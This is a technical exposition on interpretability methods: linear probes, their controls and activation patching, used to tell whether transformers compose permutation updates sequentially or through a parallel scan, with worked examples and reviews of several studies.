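A linear probe suits this test because it can't do the multiplication itself. If the vector merely stored the last two updates side by side, the probe's score for each possible product would be the sum of one number that depends on the first update and one that depends on the second. When each update is either the identity or one particular swap, their product is the identity exactly when the updates match, and no such sum can separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. If the probe succeeds on every pair, some part of the network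 must have combined the updates. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show whether training was responsible, since random layers also mix their inputs.

Finding only short segment products wouldn't be enough to show that a transformer tracks state in parallel. A sequential algorithm that handles several updates per layer might also compute short blocks, and the hybrid with four merging layers would hold products of up to 16 updates, so the probes would also need to find products of 32 and 64 updates. Failing to find these products wouldn't necessarily rule out a parallel algorithm. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, for example, positions switch off as the computation proceeds, so the segments don't always start exactly 2^l positions back. In a parity-associative model, the merged quantity may not be the full segment product.

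The test could also show whether errors beyond the tracked length come from pure counting or an unfinished scan. Zhang and Li probed nine four-layer models on A4, SL(2,3) and S4 at positions 17 to 100. The probes could identify the state's abelianization class but were near chance at identifying the state within that class. Either explanation would fit this result, but segment probes at the same positions would tell them apart.

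No published study appears to have run this test on a transformer trained on the word problem. The closest studies cover other tasks or use other methods.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) builds a transformer in which each layer doubles the number of permutations composed so far, and trains networks of this form. A five-layer network learned to compose 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps in successive stages. The shorter compositions were training labels, and the researchers fixed in advance where each layer would write its result. The experiment therefore shows that these intermediate compositions can be readable, but not that a model would form them without being trained to.

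Sanford and colleagues compared attention patterns with the lookups that a doubling solution needs. In their construction for 16 hops, layers 2 to 6 attend 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops back. In a trained six-layer model, the clearest heads in those layers matched 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, so the reach grew with depth but didn't double at every layer. In Li and colleagues' scan models, the strongest attention links form a rough tree that reaches over wider spans in later layers. Both results are limited as evidence because attention patterns show where a head reads from, but not what the vector there contains.

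*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studies similar merging in graphs. It proposes that each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and that one layer can combine two such sets, doubling the number of steps covered. The researchers tested this by reconstructing which positions copied from which, and counted an example as explained only if an unbroken chain of merges led to the last position.

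### What bends the curve

A twelve-layer network needs only seven merges to cover 100 updates, which leaves five layers for other work. If those five layers came first, only two of the 100 states would be finished after layer 6, compared with 64 if the merges came first. If they came between merges, the curve would have flat stretches. The layer at which accuracy starts to rise is therefore not very informative about the algorithm. It is more informative to measure how much the readable length grows from one rise to the next.

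The choice of positions matters just as much. The 2^l/T curve assumes that every position from 0 to T−1 counts equally. If a researcher read only the last position of 100-update sequences, a scan would produce a sudden jump, just as a constant-depth solution does. If the test lengths were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, each layer of a scan would finish one more length, and the average would rise in a straight line, as it does for the sequential algorithm when all positions count equally. Zhang and Li's probes, like their coset census, start at position 17, so they would entirely miss a four-layer scan with one merge per layer.

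A more powerful probe tends to move the curve to earlier layers. A small neural network used as a probe could multiply a few stored updates itself and output a state that the model had not yet computed. Too little training data moves the curve to later layers, especially on S5, which has 120 classes. Applying the model's own output layer avoids training a probe, but it can miss information that the lower layers encode differently. In Sesodia and colleagues' looped models, the output layer showed every hop in only one run for each number of repetitions, whereas trained probes could read every hop of a four-hop query in most runs.

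If a model encodes a state non-linearly at first, the state may be present many layers before a linear probe can read it, so probe accuracy rises late. Zhang and Li point out that their probes don't rule out such encodings. Their choice of target also makes the task harder. They numbered the members of each class in a fixed order and had the probe predict only the number, so unrelated states from different classes shared a label. As in the hexagon example, a linear probe might fail at that grouping even where it could read the individual states.

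Because the output layer is linear, training requires the answer to be linearly readable only at the top of the network. A steep rise in probe accuracy at late layers may therefore show where the model converts its results into that form, not where it computes them. This may be true of Sesodia and colleagues' 32-layer transformer, in which nodes became readable at about layer 25. When they added a training loss that applied the output layer at layers 8, 16 and 24, two runs solved the task, and nodes became readable from layer 10 in one and layer 16 in the other. The extra loss may have made steps readable that the network was already computing, or it may have led the network to learn a different algorithm.

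## Why a readable state does not show step-by-step updating

Suppose a linear probe can read the correct state at every position of a trained transformer. It is tempting to conclude that the model updates the state one step at a time. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe can read s_t from the vector at position t.
2. So the model has computed s_t.
3. So the model uses s_t to produce its answers.
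4. So the model computed s_t from the previous state, s_{t−1}.

Each of these inferences can fail, and the eight-update example is a counterexample to the last one. The tables for the sequential algorithm and the associative scan have identical bottom rows, so a probe on the last layer would be equally accurate on both. But in the scan, position 7 can't have used position 6's state, because both positions get their states in the same layer.

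The two states still satisfy s_7 = s_6 a_7, as they must if both are correct. So if a researcher reads the states at neighbouring positions and finds that the update always connects them, this confirms that the states are correct but doesn't show how the network computed them.

### Beliefs that an untrained network also contains

The gap between "readable" and "computed" shows up most clearly in hidden Markov models. A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the hidden state. The best they can track is a *belief*, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of the symbols so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

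η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**).

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the new symbol. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from hidden state i to hidden state j. Multiplying the new row by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is recursive, like s_t = s_{t−1} a_t.

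Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of one such process, Mess3, which has three hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. The beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced it. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the mapped points collapse to the centre of the triangle. The shuffling test shows that linear regression can't produce the fractal from unrelated vectors, but not how much of the belief a probe could recover from the recent symbols alone.

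*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tested exactly that, using two-layer transformers and processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The symbols indicated the hidden state clearly in one version, less clearly in a second and hardly at all in a third. All the models came close to the best possible predictions. In the easiest version, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.925, which would normally count as a clear success. The study then fitted the same kind of probe to an untrained transformer, and to a plain list of the last four symbols. The errors below measure the divergence between the recovered and correct beliefs, so lower is better. (They can't be compared between rows, because beliefs vary less when the symbols are less informative.)

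| Symbols indicate the hidden state | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Less clearly | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hardly | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The untrained network does about as well as the trained one, and the list of four symbols does better than both. An untrained transformer still passes each symbol's vector up through its layers, so a probe can recover the recent symbols. In this process, those symbols are nearly enough to infer the hidden state, because the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.65, so the information a symbol gives about the hidden state shrinks by roughly a third with every step.

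The effect of a permutation doesn't fade in this way. With random updates, the state can't be guessed if even one update is missing, so a probe trained by logistic regression on separate copies of the updates would stay at chance. A linear probe that reads states on S3 or S5 is therefore much better evidence of computation than one that reads beliefs in these hidden Markov models. The evidence is weaker for very short prefixes, because an untrained network might accidentally mix the few updates well enough for the probe to read the state. It is also weaker when the updates come from a small or uneven set, because individual updates may then be informative.

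*Markovian Circuit Tracing* also reports a case in which training did matter. The study grouped the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states and counted how often each cluster followed another. With clear symbols, training made almost no difference. With less clear symbols, the divergence from the true transition probabilities was 0.221 for trained networks, 0.271 for untrained ones and 0.355 for shuffled labels, and the trained network did better in all five runs. The belief probe had shown no difference between trained and untrained networks in that version.

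Even there, the transition counts can't establish that the network updates its state step by step. If its clusters matched the process's hidden states well, transitions between clusters would follow the process's transition probabilities, whether or not the network computed each cluster from the one before.

Probes can also decode information from untrained networks when the input is ordinary text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper's modern counterpart is a probe that classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper treats "a probe can decode this, so the network computes it" as a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed.

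### Copied, mixed or computed

A trained network can also contain the information needed to compute a value without having computed it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) studied this in four language models that solve arithmetic problems: two ordinary transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two looped ones (Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B).

The study used *minimal pairs*, which are prompts that differ in a single token. It included ten versions of each of 77 word problems, differing only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their vectors at the end of the prompt came from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten vectors from each removed everything the versions had in common, and a probe trained on the remainder could read the digit on kinds of problem it had not seen.

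The probe could read a digit even when it didn't matter for the answer. When the study added an irrelevant sentence about the benches in a park, the probe could read the number of benches. It could also read their colour, with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 in Ouro-1.4B. Information about the inputs therefore reaches the position where the answer begins, whether or not the model needs it. A probe that seems to find a computed value there may be computing it from that information.

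Shalev Merin therefore compares the probe with a *copy ceiling*. Suppose the candidate value is the remainder of a + b after division by 5. If a vector only stored a and b side by side, a linear probe on it could do no better than the same probe on a plain list of the two digits. The probe's accuracy on that list is the copy ceiling, and a higher accuracy on the vector shows that the network has combined the digits in some way.

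Even when a network has combined a and b, it may not have computed their sum. A network that mixes its inputs in an arbitrary non-linear way can make many functions of them readable at once. In Qwen2.5-7B, just before the model wrote the result of a simple sum or difference, probes could read four random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. They could read the sum and the difference just as well, although the answer required only one of them.

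To deal with this, the study changed the operation and left the rest of the problem alone. If the network computes what it needs, a + b should be more prominent in addition problems and a − b in subtraction problems. Because accuracy was already close to its maximum, the study measured prominence by the share of the activations' variance that each quantity explains, after removing the copies. Let D₊ be the share for a + b minus the share for a − b in addition problems, and D₋ the reverse in subtraction problems. Their average,

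I = (D₊ + D₋)/2,

cancels out any fixed preference for sums or differences. A value passes if D₊ and D₋ are both positive and I is clearly above zero and at least 0.30 times the share of the quantity that the model needs. The threshold came from 420 synthetic data sets that contained mixtures of the inputs but no computed value. None of them passed, and neither did any of 420 new ones.

The same idea applies to permutations, with the wrong order in place of the wrong operation. In the eight-update example, the first two updates are 213 and 132. Their product is 312 in the right order and 231 in the reverse order. A scan needs only the product in the right order, so if a probe for segment products decodes both equally well, the network may only be mixing the two updates.

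In Ouro-1.4B, the test gave a positive result for problems of the form a + b − c, in which the model never writes a + b. While the model was writing the answer, its activations contained a signal that switched between a + b and a − b as the operation changed. The signal explained less than 1% of the remaining variance. The model may have computed a + b first and then the answer, or it may have reached the answer some other way and recovered a + b by adding c back.

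Permutations have the same ambiguity because every update can be undone. The previous state is

s_{t−1} = s_t a_t⁻¹,

so a vector that contains both the current state and the latest update already determines the previous state. Even if a probe finds s_{t−1} at position t, this doesn't show that s_{t−1} came first.

### Readable where nothing uses it

A test of factual recall shows most clearly that a model may not use what it computes. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The model has to get from the city to its country and from the country to its capital, but it never writes the country down.

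From layer 12 on, a linear readout at the last token of the prompt identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. Yet replacing the entire vector at that token with one from a prompt about another country didn't change the answer in any tested layer up to layer 20. The accurate readout is therefore not strong evidence that the model has found the country and is about to look up its capital.

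The model was using the country at a different token, the last one in the city's name. Replacing the vector there in layers 4 to 12 switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. In a separate test at the same token, replacing only the directions that distinguish the 25 countries switched the answer in 79% of pairs. Replacing an equal number of random directions never did.

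Replacing the last token's vector after layer 24 did switch the answer. But by then the vector contained the capital, which identifies the country, so a readout of the country this late in the network may be a readout of the answer.

Small transformers trained from scratch behaved similarly. Their prompts contained two numbers to add or subtract, then a semicolon, six filler tokens and a third number. The models computed the intermediate result at the semicolon, eight tokens before the answer, and interventions there changed the answer. A probe could also read the result at the filler tokens, with an accuracy of 0.90 to 1.00 in four of the five models, but the models did not use those copies. So a tracked state may be readable at every later position and still influence the answer from only one position.

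Another experiment by Shalev Merin tested more directly whether a model carries an intermediate state forward. It used two-step problems from earlier work by Kudo and colleagues, such as finding a when a = 1 + b and b = 3 + 2. A step-by-step solver would compute b, keep it and then add 1. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, a probe could read b at the last prompt token with an accuracy of up to 0.58, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value.

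The experiment paired each problem with another that had the same answer but a different b, such as a = 0 + b, b = 3 + 3. If the tokens after the equation for b carried its value forward, copying their vectors from the second problem into the first would make the model compute 1 + 6 = 7, which is the answer to neither problem. Copying the vectors at all five positions between the equation and the token before the answer, after every layer, produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Copying the vector at the digit that differed between the two problems produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs. The model seems to have gone back to the original digits late in the network.

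The model may still carry some result forward weakly, because copying the five vectors between problems with the same first number but different answers produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. The tests covered only single-digit problems that the model solved correctly.

Some studies compare the readable state with the model's output instead of intervening. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested six models on tracking a variable's value through a Python program. When a model gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would. The recovered value was often the model's second-ranked output, and the probe never beat the model's output scores, so the probe's success does not show that the model had computed the right answer and then not used it.

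*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a similar gap for models trained on board-game moves. The study used a probe to read a board from each model, then compared the legal moves on that board with the moves to which the model gave a non-negligible probability. Over 15,000 test games, the models' moves agreed with the probe's board much less well than the probe's board agreed with the true one. This suggests that the models don't use the board the probe finds to predict moves, although a comparison of outputs is weaker evidence than an intervention.

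### A used state without recurrence

Even when a network uses a state, it may not have built that state from the previous one. For example, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer transformers on the Mess3 process, and the activations just before the output closely matched the correct beliefs.

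A single layer can't update a belief recursively, because its attention has no access to the belief at the previous position. It has to compute the belief at each position directly from the symbols.

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how. Their equation for the vector after attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and adds one correction for every symbol seen so far:

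r_d = π + Σ ( b(z_{d−n}) Tⁿ − π ), summed over n = 0, 1, …, d−1.

Here z_{d−n} is the symbol n places back, b(z) is the belief of an observer who has seen only the symbol z, and T is the process's transition matrix, so Tⁿ carries that belief forward n steps. No term depends on another, so the network can compute them all at once.

In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two hidden states with probability x. Carrying a belief forward by one step multiplies its distance from π by 1 − 3x, so the equation simplifies to

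r_d = π + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ ( b(z_{d−n}) − π ).

This is a weighted sum over past tokens, which is what an attention head computes. The trained heads' weights did fall off as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where n is the number of positions back, and hardly depended on which symbols were present. For x = 0.15, the relative weights are 1 at the current position, then 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09 at the four before it.

The sum is an approximation because it treats every symbol as separate evidence. The table shows a short sequence for x = 0.15, where each symbol indicates its corresponding hidden state 60% of the time. Each entry lists the probabilities of the three hidden states.

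| Symbols so far | Weighted sum | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 0 0 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0.47, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.41, 0.44, 0.15 |

After three zeros, the weighted sum assigns too high a probability to the most likely hidden state. After the 1, it still assigns slightly more probability to the first hidden state, while the correct belief assigns more to the second. In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the weighted sum. The feedforward part then transformed these activations to match the correct beliefs, processing each position separately.

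The equation also predicts when one attention head isn't enough. If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and the weights have to alternate between positive and negative, which one head can't do because attention weights can't be negative. As expected, models with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs, while models with two heads solved the problem by giving the heads opposite effects.

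Some details remain open. The match with the weighted sum gets worse when the symbols are much more or much less informative, the token vectors at the first two positions point the opposite way from the prediction, and the exact rule by which the feedforward part bends the fractal is unknown. Recurrence is still ruled out, because the model has only one layer.

The weighted sum works because Mess3 gradually forgets its past, so it doesn't work for composing permutations in S5. But before the division, the belief after several symbols is a product of matrices, η T^(x₀) T^(x₁) T^(x₂) and so on, and matrix multiplication is associative, just as composing permutations is. A deeper network could therefore combine the matrices for neighbouring symbols in a parallel scan and compute the correct belief at every position. So even when a state is defined recursively, a network could compute it either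 step by step or in parallel.

### When a failed probe is mistaken for absence

It is also a mistake to conclude that a value is absent because a probe can't find it. In Shalev Merin's work on copied digits, a standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, read the digit at the end of the prompt with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27, where chance is 0.10. The minimal-pair probe showed that the digit was present, with accuracy averaging between 0.79 and 0.88 in three of the models and reaching 0.92 to 0.97 in Ouro-1.4B.

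More data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe reached 0.52. Standard probes struggle because changing the digit barely moves the vector. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten versions of a question differed by only 5% to 7% as much as different questions did, so a standard probe has to find a small change among much larger ones, which minimal pairs remove.

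A strict accuracy threshold makes the mistake more likely. Kudo and colleagues counted a value as present only if a probe could read it with at least 90% accuracy. In the two-step problems, their kind of probe scored 0.59 on one of the two digits being added at the last prompt token, so their rule would have counted that digit as missing. Using minimal pairs to read the same digit at that token gave 1.00.

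This problem should be less serious for models trained only on permutations, since their inputs don't vary in topic or wording. In the small transformers trained from scratch, whose prompts were equally uniform, a standard probe read the computed value at the semicolon as well as minimal pairs did, at 0.99 to 1.00. When a probe fails on such a model, a non-linear encoding is the more likely cause. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the general consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the place probed.

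Minimal pairs would still be useful for the word problem. A researcher could run six versions of an S3 sequence that differ only in the first permutation and find the earliest layer at which the vectors at a later position differ. If the vectors at position 40 are identical after layer 3, nothing from the first update has reached them by that layer. If they differ, the difference could come from the state or just from a copy of the first update.

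### What each control rules out

The most common control for probes comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang were studying whether a language model's vectors encode parts of speech, and wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from what the probe itself had learned. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is again the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

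A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising, so the more powerful probe's success is much weaker evidence about the language model.

Their comparison of two layers matters for any curve of probe accuracy by depth. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), so which layer seems to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure. The first layer's accuracy may have been higher only because the word was easier to identify from that layer.

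A control with shuffled labels, like the one Sesodia and colleagues used for looped transformers, is easier to pass. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so nothing the probe memorises in training helps it on new prompts, and its accuracy stays near chance. The control therefore measures chance accuracy, not how well the probe can learn the task by itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's are too unlike real language, because a lookup table with one label per word solves them perfectly. By the same reasoning, a better control for permutations would assign random labels to pairs of updates, of which S3 has 36, because a lookup table with one label per update can't give the product of two updates. If a probe reads these random labels as well as it reads the true products, the network may only be mixing its inputs.

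| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Success by chance | The probe may do the computation itself |
| Random labels that stay fixed for each input | A probe that can memorise anything | The value may come from copies of the inputs |
| Untrained network | An effect of the architecture alone | Training may have made the inputs more readable, not computed the value |
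| Input history or copy ceiling | Separate copies of the inputs | The network may mix its inputs arbitrarily |
| Different operation, or reversed order | Arbitrary mixing | The value may be unused, or derived from the answer |
| Replacing activations | A readable value that has no effect | The value may not come from the previous state |

These controls need checking too. Shalev Merin's first version of the operation swap compared accuracies, and it failed to detect a value that the model certainly computed. The later version, based on variance, detected that value. But in the small transformers it also gave a positive result at every position where the value was present, including those where interventions had no effect. In a later batch of 270 synthetic data sets, one also passed although it contained no computed value.

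An intervention meant to change a computed value can instead change a copied digit. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the intermediate value b in a short format, replacing the directions associated with b changed what it wrote in 30% of pairs. Some of those directions overlapped with the ones that held a copied digit. After the study excluded the overlap, the figure fell to 2%. Nearly all of the effect came from the copy, so the first result was not good evidence that the model had computed b early.

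Removing the overlap may also remove much of the value itself. In two out of five of the small transformers, a version of the intervention that kept only 26% to 44% of the relevant directions missed a value that the model was definitely using. An intervention that has no effect is therefore informative only if the same method has detected a value of similar strength elsewhere.

### What readability can still exclude

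Probes can rule out algorithms even when they can't identify the one a model uses, and this is the best defence of them. A sequential algorithm that handles k updates per layer can't have computed s_t, the state after t updates, before layer t/k, so finding s_t with a probe at an earlier layer rules that algorithm out.

Suppose a probe can read s_63 at position 63 after layer 6. If the permutations are random, the network has combined all 64 updates by then. A sequential algorithm would have to handle at least 11 updates per layer, which on S5 would take a lookup table with about 9 × 10^24 entries. The result would also rule out the hybrid with blocks of 16, which has covered only 48 updates by layer 6.

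This reasoning holds even if the model doesn't use s_63. If the readable state were only a by-product, some part of the network would still have combined 64 updates in six layers. The network might in principle also contain a slower, sequential route that produces the answers, and only an intervention could rule that out.

The argument requires knowing the longest prefix whose state is readable at a given layer. Li and colleagues' breakdown by sequence length shows this, but their averaged curves don't.

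Probes can also provide positive evidence for step-by-step computation when the intermediate results have a distinctive order. On a task that involves following links, a doubling solution needs the nodes 1, 2 and 4 hops away, but not the node 3 hops away. The step-by-step pattern in Sesodia and colleagues' looped transformers included the node 3 hops away. Their ordinary transformer solved the task without showing this pattern, so solving the task doesn't by itself produce it.

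They then tested whether the looped models depended on these intermediate results. After a chosen number of loops, they replaced the vectors at the answer position with those from a prompt that had the same links but a different starting node, then ran the remaining loops. The resulting answers showed that the models were using the readable nodes. The corresponding experiment for permutations has to involve changing the earliest update and measuring which positions still carry its effect at each layer.

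## Swapping activations to follow the prefix through the layers

Changing the first permutation in a sequence changes every state after it, so that permutation is useful for tracing information through the layers. If activation patching between two runs that differ only in that permutation switches the answer, the copied vectors contained the information about it that the remaining computation required.

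### Prefix patching step by step

In the eight-update example, the *clean* sequence begins with 213 and ends in state 231. Replacing the first update with 132 gives a *corrupted* sequence that ends in 312. Li and colleagues then use *prefix patching*:

1. Run the clean sequence and save the vectors h(t,l).
2. Run the corrupted sequence as far as a chosen layer l.
3. Overwrite the vectors at positions 0 to t with the saved ones.
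4. Run the remaining layers and read the answer at the last position.

They repeat this for every layer and every prefix length. To score each patch, let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The *normalised logit difference* is

NLD = ( LD(patched) − LD(corrupted) ) / ( LD(clean) − LD(corrupted) ).

The NLD is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. Suppose the clean run gives 231 a probability of 0.90 and 312 a probability of 0.02. Its LD is ln 45, or 3.81. If the corrupted run swaps those probabilities, its LD is −3.81. If the patched run gives 231 a probability of 0.60 and 312 a probability of 0.20, its LD is ln 3, or 1.10, so the NLD is (1.10 + 3.81) / 7.61 = 0.64.

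The NLD compares only two answers, so a value of 0.5 can mean either that the model splits its probability between them or that it gives a third answer and assigns the two equally low probabilities.

Patching all the positions at any one layer gives an NLD of 1, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves more generally that replacing every position of a layer has the same effect as replacing the whole input. It is therefore more informative to find the shortest prefix that restores the answer when patched. The last position of that prefix is the *patching frontier*.

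### Which positions the answer still depends on

For each algorithm, the table lists the positions that the answer at position 7 still depends on after each layer. The first position in each entry is the frontier, because it is the only one listed whose vector contains the first update.

| After layer | Sequential, 1 per layer | Sequential, 3 per layer | Scan | Constant depth, finished by layer 2 |
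|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–7 | 0–7 | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| 1 | 1–7 | 3–7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0–7 |
| 2 | 2–7 | 6, 7 | 3, 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3–7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the sequential algorithm, the frontier moves one position per layer and reaches position 7 after layer 7. In the scan, it moves from position 0 to 1, then 3, then 7 in three layers. Position 1 gets the first update from position 0 in layer 1, position 3 gets the first two updates from position 1 in layer 2, and position 7 gets the first four from position 3 in layer 3. In the constant-depth solution, the frontier jumps from position 0 to the last position.

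(For S3, the jump can come a little earlier. If the changed update has a different parity, it flips the signs of later rotations, so the difference spreads to later positions as soon as the parities are ready.)

The doubling is this regular only when the sequence length is a power of two. For an answer at position 99, the standard scan needs position 35 after layer 6 and position 3 after layer 5. Position 3 has had its state since layer 2, so the frontier over layers 0 to 7 is 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 35, 99. In general, the frontier after layer l is the remainder when the last position is divided by 2^l. A scan that split each prefix in half, as Li and colleagues describe, would give a smoother curve. Sequences of 64 or 128 updates avoid this irregularity.

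Li and colleagues changed only the first update, but changing a later one would separate the algorithms further. In the sequential algorithm with one update per layer, a change to a_4 affects only position 4 until s_3 is ready, so its frontier doesn't move until layer 5. In the scan, the frontier moves to position 5 in layer 1 and to position 7 in layer 2. If the sequential algorithm processed 100 updates in blocks of nine, one block per layer, a change at position 80 would stay there for eight layers.

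### The frontiers in trained models

Li and colleagues' patching results fell into two clusters on both S3 and S5. In the scan models, the distance the frontier moved grew roughly exponentially with depth. The parity-associative models had a similar frontier, but they also had a middle region beyond it where restoring the prefix only partly restored the answer. The models with the scan's probing pattern were exactly those with its patching pattern.

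The middle region comes from averaging two kinds of sequence pair. If the original and replacement updates have the same parity, so do the two final states, and the model only has to correct the rest of the state. If the parities differ, restoring a prefix can correct the rest of the state while leaving the parity wrong.

Suppose the replacement for 213 is 231, so the corrupted answer is 213, and suppose the model represents each state by its parity and by which of the pairs {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321} it belongs to. After the parity layers, the last position already holds the corrupted run's parity, which is odd. Restoring enough of the prefix then gives that position the clean run's pair, {231, 321}, so the model answers 321, which is neither the clean answer, 231, nor the corrupted one. The clean answer matches this mixture only in its pair, and the corrupted answer only in its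 parity. If the model gives those two answers similar probabilities, the NLD is about 0.5.

Li and colleagues confirmed that answers in this region have the wrong parity. They also plotted pairs with equal parities separately from pairs with opposite parities. With equal parities, both kinds of model had the exponential frontier. With opposite parities, the scan models still had it, but in the parity-associative models the parity switched at roughly the same depth for all prefix lengths, around layers 3 to 5.

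This is better evidence for a separate parity count than the parity probe, because it doesn't require parity to be linearly readable and it shows that the parity affects the answer. The depths don't match exactly, since the probes found parity at about layer 2. The last position may contain the parity for a few layers while still depending on the other positions for it.

Li and colleagues also deleted vectors by replacing them with zeros. In *suffix patching*, they deleted the vectors at every position from t through the second-to-last. They kept the last position because it contains the accumulated result, and deleting it would nearly always destroy the answer. In *window patching*, they deleted a short run of positions, in this case one position at a time. They scored each deletion by the share of the clean run's LD that disappeared, so a score of 0 means no damage.

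In both kinds of model, the suffix that could be deleted without damage grew exponentially with depth. In early layers, deleting almost any single position caused damage, and in later layers the important positions were increasingly far apart. Both results match the scan column of the table, where eight needed positions become four, then two, then one. A sequential algorithm predicts nearly the opposite for suffixes, because each later update stays at its own position until the state reaches it. With one update per layer, deleting position 6 would change the answer at any layer up to the sixth.

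### Supporting evidence from attention

If some models count odd updates, some of their attention heads might treat odd and even updates differently. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd updates than to even ones. They tested lengths from 5 to 80 on S3 and from 5 to 50 on S5.

| Model | Three highest scores |
|---|---|
| Parity-associative, S3 | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% |
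| Parity-associative, S5 | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% |
| Scan, S3 | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% |
| Scan, S5 | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% |

The high-scoring heads, called *parity heads*, are all in the first four layers. Some cover only part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end.

The gap between the models is very large, but the scores don't explain how the heads compute parity. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attended equally to every odd update and to nothing else would give three of them the same total weight as four. The model would need some other reference to recover the count. The scores also don't show that the model uses these heads. Testing that would require patching them.

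The tree-like attention in the scan models is weaker evidence. To draw it, Li and colleagues kept only links with a weight above 0.95 that were among the strongest at both ends, and then only those connected to the final answer. Tracing a few links back from a single point usually produces a branching pattern. The links also span wider distances in later layers, which is more informative than the branching. The trees contain redundant and crossing links, which Li and colleagues suspect are several overlaid trees, as a scan that computes every prefix product would produce.

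### From where information is to what it is

A patching frontier shows where the first update's influence is but not what form it takes. A network that only collected updates and multiplied them at the end would also have the frontier 0, 1, 3, 7. After layer l, each position would hold an unmultiplied list of its last 2^l updates, and the last position would finally multiply its whole list. Multiplying a long list in one step would take an enormous lookup table, but a real network could work this way over short stretches.

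A sharper test is to replace one product with another and use group multiplication to predict the exact new answer. Suppose position 3 holds the state s_3 = 132, and a researcher replaces its vector with one from a *donor* run whose first four updates multiply to 312. The last four updates of the *recipient*, the run that receives the vector, multiply to 213. If position 3 supplies the state, the new answer should be 312 followed by 213, which is 321.

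The same method can test for segment products. Suppose the donor's last four updates are all 231. Their product is also 231, so the donor's final state is 312 followed by 231, which is 123. The researcher copies the donor's vector at position 7 into the recipient after layer 2. The recipient answers 231 without the swap, and each algorithm predicts a different answer with the swap.

| Algorithm | What the copied vector contains | New answer |
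|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 1 or 3 updates per layer | The donor's last update, 231 | s_6 followed by 231 = 132 |
| Scan | The product of the donor's last four updates, 231 | s_3 followed by 231 = 213 |
| Parity-associative, with signed rotations | The donor's parity, and its last four signed rotations | 312 |
| Constant depth | The donor's state, 123 | 123 |

For the parity-associative entry, the recipient's first four signed rotations sum to −2 and the donor's last four sum to 4. The total is 2, and the donor's parity is even, which gives 312.

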